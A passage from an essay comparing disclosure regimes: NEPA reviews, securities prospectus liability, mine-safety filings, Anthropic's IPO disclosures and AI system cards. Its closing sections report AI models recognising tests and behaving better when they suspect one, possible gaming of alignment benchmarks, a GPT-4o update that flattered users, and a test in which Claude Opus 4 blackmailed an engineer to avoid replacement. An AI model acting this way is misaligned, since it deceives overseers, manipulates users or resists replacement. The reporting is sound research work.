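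CEQ calculated in 2020 that agencies took an average of 4.5 years to go from the notice of intent to a decision for statements finished between 2010 and 2018. The median was 3.5 years, so a minority of very slow cases raised the average. Final statements averaged 661 pages. The Government Accountability Office found few figures on cost, but the Department of Energy had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per EIS between 2003 and 2012. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, excluding appendices.

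Litigation adds to the delay. Joule Post reported that in the Resources for the Future study, projects that faced a legal challenge took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest. The lawsuits probably did not cause the whole 15-month gap, because opponents may sue over the most difficult projects, some of which would have been slow anyway. The Breakthrough Institute put the average delay to litigated energy projects at 3.9 years, but it counted up to the end of the appeal, and a developer may be able to keep building during that time.

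Critics of NEPA argue that most of this time is wasted, because the agencies usually win. The argument is strongest for wind and solar power, where delay keeps older and dirtier power stations running. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow offer some wider support in *Infrastructure Costs* (2023). They found that the real cost of building a mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, and that the increase coincided with growth in citizens' power to object, which came partly from NEPA. They could not separate NEPA's effect from those of other changes in the period.

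Defenders reply that the Act is blamed for delays that have other causes. A 2022 study of about 41,000 Forest Service decisions by Ruple and two colleagues found that a simpler level of review often did not bring a faster decision. They attributed much of the delay to short-staffed offices, unstable budgets and slow answers from applicants. If they are right, shortening the statements will save less time than critics hope. Both sides may well be right about different projects, since most Forest Service decisions are small and most of the complaints concern large ones.

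### The law in December 2026

For decades agencies followed a single set of NEPA regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had written. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that CEQ had never had the authority to issue binding rules, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to propose withdrawing the regulations (Venable, *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations*, 2026). CEQ removed them that February and confirmed the decision the following year (CEQ, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). By the summer of 2025 many agencies had published their own replacements, some of which no longer guarantee the public a chance to comment on a draft.

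Under the budget law of July 2025, developers can also pay for a faster review. A company that pays 125 per cent of the expected cost is entitled to a full EIS within a year, or an assessment within six months. A Senate committee's draft would also have protected most paid reviews from lawsuits. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, called that version "a pay-to-play scheme", according to ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option*. Congress dropped the protection before passing the law.

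Whitehouse then co-sponsored a much larger reform, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, and its changes to NEPA took effect immediately. According to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026), business groups, fossil-fuel and renewable-energy companies and many unions supported the Act, while most Democrats voted against it.

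| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision injures | People who raised the issue in public comments and allege direct harm |
| What a court can do about a bad review | Cancel the approval, stop the work or send the review back | Send the review back while the project continues |

The last row matters most because Section 1110 makes sending the decision back "without vacatur or issuance of an injunction" the only remedy, as Sankar (2026) points out in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. Sankar works for Earthjustice, which brings many of these lawsuits, and argues that NEPA will become almost impossible to enforce. Another section of the Act severely restricts an agency's power to change a permit after issuing it. An agency might therefore correct its study, discover serious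 harm and be unable to do anything about it.

In a letter titled *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, dozens of environmental law scholars listed "No Remedy for a Proven Violation" among 12 provisions they wanted removed (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026). The lawyer David Bookbinder predicted that agencies would now put as little effort as possible into their reviews. But in a memo on the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), he conceded that 150 days is enough time to decide whether to sue, and that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits because agencies usually reached the same decision the second time.

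That concession helps the Act's supporters, because if a second study rarely changes the decision, cancelling the permit mostly punishes the developer for the agency's mistake. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster building, describes NEPA reviews as burdensome and vulnerable to litigation, and notes that the bill writes public comment into the statute. But a penalty can be useful even if courts seldom impose it, because an agency that fears losing its permit may do better work the first time. IFP acknowledged in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* that a similar remedy in the SPEED Act, an earlier bill that passed the House, treats a minor technical error and a fundamental failure of analysis alike.

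Agencies now have a stronger incentive to avoid publishing a statement late than to avoid publishing a bad one. Bookbinder notes that if an agency misses a deadline, its head may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency has published the review and finished the project's outstanding permits. No comparable sanction applies if the agency publishes the review on time and a court finds it inadequate.

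As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) calls the result of a NEPA review "an informational document" and states that NEPA does not mandate a particular outcome. This would put the rule from *Methow Valley* into the statute. Other laws still set their own tests for a mine or pipeline, but under NEPA a permit can now stand even if a court finds the study behind it inadequate, which brings the EIS much closer to a filing-based regime.

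Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Researchers could then compare statements from before and after the change to see whether agencies promise less mitigation, or alter fewer projects in response to comments, now that a bad statement no longer puts the permit at risk. They would have to allow for the effects of *Seven County*, the loss of the common regulations and the new deadlines, which all came within two years of one another.

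## Whether liability for false statements makes securities filings reliable

A company that sells shares with a false registration statement may have to compensate buyers for their losses, even if its managers honestly believed the statement. That rule is much harsher than the one for a developer whose permit rests on an inadequate environmental study. Researchers also have ninety years of filings and share prices to study, and no comparable record exists for driverless cars.

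### How a registration statement takes effect

When President Franklin Roosevelt proposed the Securities Act after the crash of 1929, he wanted to add "let the seller also beware" to the old rule of buyer beware. Congress required registration for all but exempt sales, such as private placements, and did not ask federal officials to decide which investments were good.

Section 8(a) of the Act sets the 20-day wait before a statement takes effect, and an amendment normally restarts the wait. A company could file, wait and sell without hearing from the SEC. Companies rarely do this, partly because they set the price the night before the sale, which leaves no time for another 20-day wait. Instead, they include a delaying amendment, which postpones the effective date until the SEC sets one. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has this standard wording. SEC staff then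 read the filing and send comments, the company revises it, and the SEC declares it effective once the staff have no more questions.

A company formally chooses whether to include the delaying amendment, but the SEC can encourage it to do so. The agency can refuse to let a plainly incomplete statement take effect. If it finds a false or missing material fact, it can give the company a chance to be heard and then issue a stop order, which suspends the registration and halts sales.

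A company may not present any of this as approval. Every prospectus must state that the SEC has not approved the securities or judged the document accurate or adequate. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds the usual warning: "Any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense."

Large, established companies skip the review altogether. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2005, a company with at least $700 million of shares in public hands and a good reporting record can file a shelf registration that takes effect immediately and covers sales over the next three years. American law has few, if any, purer examples of a system based on filing alone, but the company still faces the full penalties for a false statement.

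### Who pays if the statement is false

Section 11 of the Act lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out one that it needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually need not have read the document, but they must show that their shares came from that registration, which becomes difficult once other shares are trading.

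| Who can be sued | Main defence |
|---|---|
| The company | None based on care or good faith |
| Directors, and the executives who signed | They investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement |
| Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares | The same, with damages limited to the value of the shares they underwrote |
| Auditors and other named experts | The same, but only for the parts they prepared or certified |

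Directors and underwriters can rely on an auditor's part of the document without investigating it, unless they had reason to doubt it. Any defendant can avoid liability by proving that the buyer already knew the truth, and can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the loss. Suppose a buyer pays $20 for a share and sells it for $12. The claim is for $8, but if the defendants prove that a general fall in the market caused $5 of that loss, they owe $3.

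The defence of reasonable investigation gives people with access to the company a reason to check its claims. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a federal judge in New York heard a case about a builder of bowling alleys that went bankrupt the year after it sold bonds. The underwriters' lawyers had questioned the company's managers but had not checked their answers against contracts and minutes they could have asked to see. The judge held that this was not an investigation. He also refused to excuse a director who had joined the board about a month before the sale and relied on his colleagues. Nobody in a similar position has to investigate the Texas statement on driverless cars or a VSSA.

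Even so, the threat of liability did not stop WorldCom, a telephone company, from hiding billions of dollars of costs. It sold nearly $12 billion of bonds in May 2001, using a shelf registration, and collapsed the following year. The banks that had underwritten the bonds paid investors about $6 billion to settle, and its former outside directors paid about $25 million of their own money. Such personal payments are rare. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything themselves. Insurers or the company nearly always paid.

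A company can also make itself less likely to owe damages by selling its shares at a lower price instead of writing a better document, because section 11 compensates buyers only for a fall below the offering price. *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg, 2012) compared successive drafts of prospectuses and found that companies used both fuller disclosure and lower prices to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that fuller disclosure protected them from a wider range of claims. This is some of the better evidence that liability affects what companies write.

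*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, gives the most direct estimate of how often companies deceive investors. When the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The paper compares the frauds that came to light at those companies with the frauds found elsewhere. It estimates that only about a third of frauds are normally detected, and that about 10 per cent of large public companies are committing securities fraud in a given year. The estimate concerns companies' continuing reports more than their first registration statements, and it assumes that Andersen's clients were otherwise typical. If it is roughly right, most securities filings are honest, but a reader can't safely assume that any particular one is, and a penalty has to be about three times the gain from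 a fraud to deter it.

### Six weeks without reviewers

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and most SEC staff stopped work. A company could still remove its delaying amendment and wait 20 days for its registration statement to take effect. Rule 430A lets a company leave the price out of its registration statement and add it just after the statement takes effect, but Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025) explains that companies normally cannot use that rule if they rely on the 20-day wait. They would have had to set a price almost three weeks before selling.

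On 9 October the SEC's staff removed the obstacle by announcing that they would not recommend action against companies that left the price out, so a company could now go public by filing and waiting. They explained that staff were "not available to review or accelerate" registrations, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025).

Several companies did so. MapLight Therapeutics, a drug developer, raised about $250 million in late October. Navan, which sells software for managing business travel, raised about $920 million a few days later, and BETA Technologies, which makes electric aircraft, raised about $1 billion in early November.

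Lawyers reminded their clients that the rules still applied, including those on fraud and liability. Dorsey & Whitney (2025) warned that the SEC could ask a company to restore the delaying amendment if staff returned within the 20 days, or could review the statement after it took effect and seek a stop order. Skadden (2025) advised companies to consider whether removing the amendment suited their circumstances.

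Companies submitted more than 900 registration statements of all kinds during the shutdown, according to Lewis Brisbois' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025). Most presumably waited in the backlog for review. The staff let companies that had already started the 20-day period finish it. Goodwin (2025) noted that the new guidance no longer mentioned asking companies to restore the delaying amendment, though the staff did remind them about misstatements and omissions.

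There was no obvious increase in bad offerings afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the SEC's review is unnecessary. Only a few companies went public this way, and many had submitted drafts months earlier and already answered comments. Companies with something awkward to explain may have preferred to wait. Navan's shares fell 20 per cent on their first day, but its bankers may simply have set the price too high. Buyers can bring a section 11 claim up to three years after an offering, so some false statements from that autumn may not have been discovered yet. The episode does show that companies and their bankers will go ahead without a review when they remain liable for mistakes.

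### When states judged the merits

Some American states used to judge whether a securities offering was fair to investors, which Congress had not let the SEC do. Kansas passed an influential law in 1911 that let an official refuse an offering as unfair, and many other states later adopted some form of this "merit review." A company that satisfied the SEC could still be unable to sell its shares in a state that refused the offering.

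In December 1980, Massachusetts barred Apple from selling its new shares to the state's residents because regulators considered them too risky at $22 each. The decision looked more defensible at first, since by the summer of 1982 the price had fallen to about half of what the first buyers paid. By the end of 2025, each of those shares had split into 224, worth about $60,000 altogether. Opponents of merit review have cited the case ever since the ban, but one famous mistake is weak evidence about the policy. The law was meant to keep residents from investing in companies that would fail, and people have forgotten the ones that Massachusetts refused and that then did.

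Congress ended this arrangement for most large offerings in the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, which stopped states from reviewing the merits of securities listed on the main national exchanges, though states may still prosecute fraud. The sponsors of the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act want a similar trade-off for driverless cars, in which a safety case would override state bans. The 1996 trade-off gave investors more in exchange for the loss of state review, because a listed company had already met the exchange's own standards, had usually been through an SEC review, and remained liable to buyers under section 11.

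### Whether investors gained

*Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), by the economist George Stigler, set off a long argument. Stigler compared large new issues of industrial shares from the 1920s, before the SEC existed, with those from 1949 to 1955. In both periods the average new issue fell by about a fifth relative to the market in its first year. He concluded that registration had done investors little good.

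Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that Stigler had made errors in his data and passed over differences that favoured the later period, when new issues did better over longer holding periods. They also pointed out that returns had come to vary much less. This matters because a disclosure law may not raise the average return. If buyers in the 1920s knew that some issues were bad but not which ones, they would have paid less for all of them. Better information would then mainly reduce the number of unexpected losses.

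Carol Simon tested this more carefully in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (1989). She compared issues from 1926 to 1933 with issues from 1934 to 1939, and separated the New York Stock Exchange, which already had demanding rules, from smaller exchanges. Average returns on the New York exchange did not change significantly. On the smaller exchanges, shares in companies new to the market were badly overpriced before the Act but not afterwards. The spread of returns narrowed on both types of exchange.

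Her result suggests that compulsory disclosure helps most where readers had little other information. Another possible explanation is that the Act pushed riskier companies out of the public market and into private sales, which need no registration, as Gregg Jarrell had argued in 1981. If so, public investors were safer partly because the worst companies no longer sold to them. That would still be a success for a permit system, which is meant to keep the worst applicants out, but it would not mean that any company had become more honest.

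Two other studies looked at the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires regular reports from companies whose shares already trade. In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared the roughly 62 per cent of New York-listed companies in his study that had published their sales figures before the law required it with the 38 per cent that had not. If the new information was valuable, shares in the second group should have behaved differently from the rest, but Benston found no measurable benefit. His comparison could not detect a gain that all the companies shared, such as greater public trust in the market. The companies that withheld their sales figures had also been publishing balance sheets before the law.

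Congress created a better test in 1964, when it extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges, many of which had disclosed much less. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, compares those companies with listed ones that the change did not affect. Between the proposal of the law and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than the comparison group, after adjustment for company size and similar factors. Their shares also rose by about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

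This is the strongest evidence that investors valued compulsory disclosure, although the amendments also added rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, which may account for part of the gain. The researchers thought the law had made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. They could not tell how much of the gain was new wealth and how much had moved from insiders to other shareholders.

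None of these studies separates the effect of liability from the effect of having to disclose. The 1933 Act introduced both at once, so a regulator who wanted to require safety documents without penalizing false ones couldn't rely on Simon's results.

### Who reads the filings

A filing can influence a share price only if somebody uses it. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald studied the 2003 to 2012 logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database. After removing requests that appeared to come from automated programs, they found that people opened the average company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day of filing and the day after. This understates readership, because some investors get the same information through data services, but the number is still small for a document that takes a public company months to prepare.

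Investors also seem to miss changes in companies' published reports. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with its earlier ones. Companies mostly repeat the previous text, so a large change in wording tends to signal news, usually bad. Share prices barely moved when the changed reports came out, then fell over the following months as the problems became apparent. An investor who bought the companies that had changed little and bet against those that had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than standard models predict, with the largest gains from changes to the section on risks.

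Those profits have probably shrunk now that anyone can use software to compare two reports. But the study is still useful evidence about liability, because companies were reporting bad news in their filings, as the law required, before the market understood it.

### What happened at the mines

The best direct evidence on whether securities filings make anyone physically safer comes from mining. The Mine Safety and Health Administration inspects American mines and publishes its findings online. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required mine operators that report to the SEC to repeat much of this record in their filings. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists violations, orders, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths among the required disclosures. Crowell & Moring's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements*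 (2010) explains that these include orders to clear a mine because of imminent danger. Companies must report such an order within four business days.

Because the facts were already public, any change in behaviour had to come from repeating them to investors. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule. Lori Bennear had made a similar comparison of factories under state planning laws.

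A working version of the study covered 151 owners that reported to the SEC. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that, after the rule, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent at those owners' mines relative to other owners' mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. Another version put both reductions at about 11 per cent. Output per worker also fell.

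The fall in productivity makes symbolic compliance less likely. Stopping work to repair a roof support reduces the coal a mine produces per hour, but merely improving the paperwork should not. The two safety measures also come from different sources. Companies report their own injuries and might hide some, but federal inspectors write the citations.

An explosion that killed 29 workers at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010 might explain the improvement instead. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, reported to the SEC. If inspectors, journalists and company boards then paid special attention to other large listed owners, those owners might have improved without the new rule. Counting citations per inspection hour corrects for extra inspections, but not for greater fear of another disaster. I still find the result fairly convincing, because it appears in several measures and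 the change in one of them cost the companies money.

One way repeating a public fact could change conduct is by bringing it to investors' attention. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices reacted to the filings, and concluded that disclosure in financial reports seemed to make investors more aware of safety problems. In an earlier version of the paper, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, they reported that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 per cent around the disclosure of an imminent-danger order. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, about 18 times the largest fine then available for a single flagrant violation. Investors could have learned about the order and the filing within days of each other, so part of the fall may reflect the danger itself, including the cost of closing part of the mine.

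The disclosure could also work by influencing the company's own managers, even if hardly anyone outside the company opens the report. A chief executive who never looked at the inspectors' website has to certify the annual report personally, and the lawyers and directors who review it will see the list of violations too.

The mining rule makes companies publish a record they cannot easily alter, which Spence called an index in his work on job applicants, and publish it where executives will find it hard to ignore. It does not require them to describe their approach to safety. The results are therefore a good argument for putting a robotaxi company's crash record in its annual report, but a much weaker one for putting its VSSA there.

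### Anthropic's safety threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, made a very different kind of safety disclosure in the registration statement for its upcoming sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI speeding up the development of more AI. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of its pace, meaning two years' normal progress in one, and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

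Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to do so in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

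In the last version Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress, but a customer who read only the system card would have missed the statement about expected progress, which was more important.

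Securities law may explain some of the rewording. Federal courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something may happen when it already has. A lawyer who knew that Anthropic had missed an acceleration before would want the document to admit it. The State of AI, an online publication, argues more broadly that Anthropic had long been able to talk about extreme risks with little consequence to itself, and even with some commercial benefit, but that in a prospectus it can be held liable for false statements.

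That liability is potentially large. Section 11 limits damages to the offering price, and in its amendment of 17 November Anthropic proposed offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour that protects many companies' forecasts. But the law mainly deters unjustified reassurance. Buyers would struggle to show that they lost money because Anthropic had warned them of a danger, so a company risks little by warning too much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the October version, describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate and criticises Anthropic for playing down the danger from AI. Anthropic's dated statement that it had met a specific threshold was unusually informative among so many general warnings.

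Proving the determination false would also be difficult, because it is an opinion about the future. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors would have to show that Anthropic did not believe the determination, or had left out facts about its basis that made it misleading. Outsiders have little evidence to use, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts.

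The law also protects investors rather than everyone an AI system might harm. Someone injured by an AI system has no section 11 claim unless they also bought the shares, and shareholders have no claim if the price stays above what they paid. A danger that falls entirely on outsiders may not be material. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

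Accurately reporting the threshold also does not require Anthropic to act on it. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, test its models' alignment and strengthen security. It recommends more demanding measures to the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to taking them alone. It can also rewrite the policy, and it issued three new versions between late April and early July 2026. If it changed its plans and told investors, it would comply with securities law.

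On 30 November, 20 days after the amendment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The filing probably did not cause the pause. In September, before Anthropic had published any version of its prospectus, Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down.

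## What AI model cards disclose and leave out

Customers choosing between AI models rely mainly on system cards, which developers write themselves and no official approves. By contrast, a buyer of Anthropic's shares can sue over a false prospectus. The format began as a one- or two-page record for much simpler software, and the longest cards now run to hundreds of pages.

### From two pages to hundreds

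*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards to prevent failures that developers kept missing. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, but this came to light only after customers were using them. A single overall accuracy figure can hide such a problem. A model card would report results by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, so that buyers could see where a system performs poorly before using it.

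The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under intended use, the developer names both suitable and unsuitable uses. One of the two sample cards covered a tool for detecting toxic comments. An early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. Someone running a forum for gay teenagers could have used these results to choose between the two versions.

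Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods and accepted that some could not describe their training data. They also recognised that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and saw cards as one of several tools, alongside outside audits.

A developer can test a comment filter on its one job, but can't list in advance every use of a large language model, which people ask to write code, discuss an illness or answer questions about viruses. AI laboratories therefore began testing models for dangerous abilities and describing the filters and monitoring around them, which is why the documents are called "system cards". OpenAI used the term for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and published a card of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in March 2023. Reporting results for different groups of people was the main purpose of the original model card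 format, but now takes up a small part of these documents.

### A card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. Some claims in the card's summary are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

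| What Anthropic wrote | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1's cyber filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch | Send harmless requests and count the refusals, but the comparison also needs the old filters |
| Mythos 5.1 substantially beats Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card | Rerun any public tests, given access to Mythos |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way of defeating the safeguards, for Fable 5.1 | Disprove it by finding one |
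| The model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but falls short of replacing the rare experts a new weapon would need | Very little, because the tests are sensitive and the conclusion is a judgement |
| The model's ability to speed up Anthropic's own research is in line with current trends | Almost nothing without internal data |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low" | Read Anthropic's reasoning, but there is no agreed test |

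The claims that matter most to the public are the hardest to check, and some are less informative than they look. A model can keep to a trend that is itself speeding up, so readers can't tell from the sentence about research how fast Anthropic is moving. Anthropic did report that outside testing by METR was consistent with its assessment, and it admitted some uncertainty about the weapons threshold.

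### What surveys of cards have found

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Of the site's 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

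| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found results in only about 27 per cent of evaluation sections, or roughly 4 per cent of all cards, though their method sorted sentences by topic and may have missed figures in tables. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come from software that builds a model and fills in part of the card automatically, but these would still have passed a check for completeness.

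Most of those cards came from small developers and predate ChatGPT. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 newer cards from the same site. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80 per cent had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The researchers found 947 different section names across these cards and documents from five leading models, so finding the same information in two cards can take some work.

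The *Atlas* also used AI to score how complete companies' documentation was, and gave xAI, the developer of Grok, about 80 per cent. In the same month, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100. Most of the gap is probably because the *Index* checks for specific facts about the whole business, including its training data and how people use its models. How open a company appears can therefore depend on the checklist used.

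The average *Index* score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular developer became more secretive. Companies tended to publish results on abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. Many also failed to report train-test overlap, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data.

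The *Index* scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. That would explain why companies can publish enough to avoid suspicion and stop there, even though Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts full disclosure.

Documentation is thinner for agents, AI products that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Some of these agents run on a model that has its own card, but tests of a model's answers may miss what happens when an agent can delete files or spend money.

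### Late and missing cards

In 2023 OpenAI and Google were among the companies that promised the White House they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Both later launched well-known products without one, as did xAI.

| Product | Launch | Card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
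| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It then published a six-page card while the model was still in preview, and a longer report later. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. A month later it opened a web page of safety results that included results for GPT-4.1. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but readers had to wait six weeks for the results.

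OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable, since writing a full card for every minor update would waste time. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models and when an experiment becomes a launch. Also, if a card comes three weeks late, users don't have it when they know least about the product.

Cards tied to a launch also leave out models that companies use only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Because Anthropic had no plans to release the model, the public learned of it from a periodic risk report. Leaving out such models matters if they help to build their successors. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), when METR studied Anthropic's progress, one of the most useful facts it had about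 each model was the date most employees gained access.

### Why good results prove little

The developer usually chooses the tests, decides what counts as a pass and grades the results. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may have taught the models to game them. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often did not explain why their results supported their conclusions about danger.

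Small choices in how a test is run can greatly change the result. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 20 per cent of attempts. If each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time. A developer could honestly report either figure, and a reader who doesn't know how many attempts were allowed can't compare the model with a rival. Outsiders also need the prompts, tools and time limit to repeat the test.

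The public may not get the version that the developer tested. Anthropic ran many of its September tests on Mythos, while most customers use Fable. Testing Mythos is a cautious way to assess weapons risks, because it has fewer safeguards, but it doesn't show how well Fable's filters work. A model can also change after its system card is published. In April 2025, eight months after publishing the card for GPT-4o, OpenAI updated the model, which was then the main one behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI admitted that its checks before the update had not included a specific test for flattery.

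Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave well only during the test.

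### Companies that published bad news

Some model cards disclose results that are more specific and less flattering than anything in the VSSAs described earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model made up answers to 33 per cent of the questions in a test about people, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. The following month Anthropic published results from an invented scenario in which Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the scenario described the replacement model as sharing its values.

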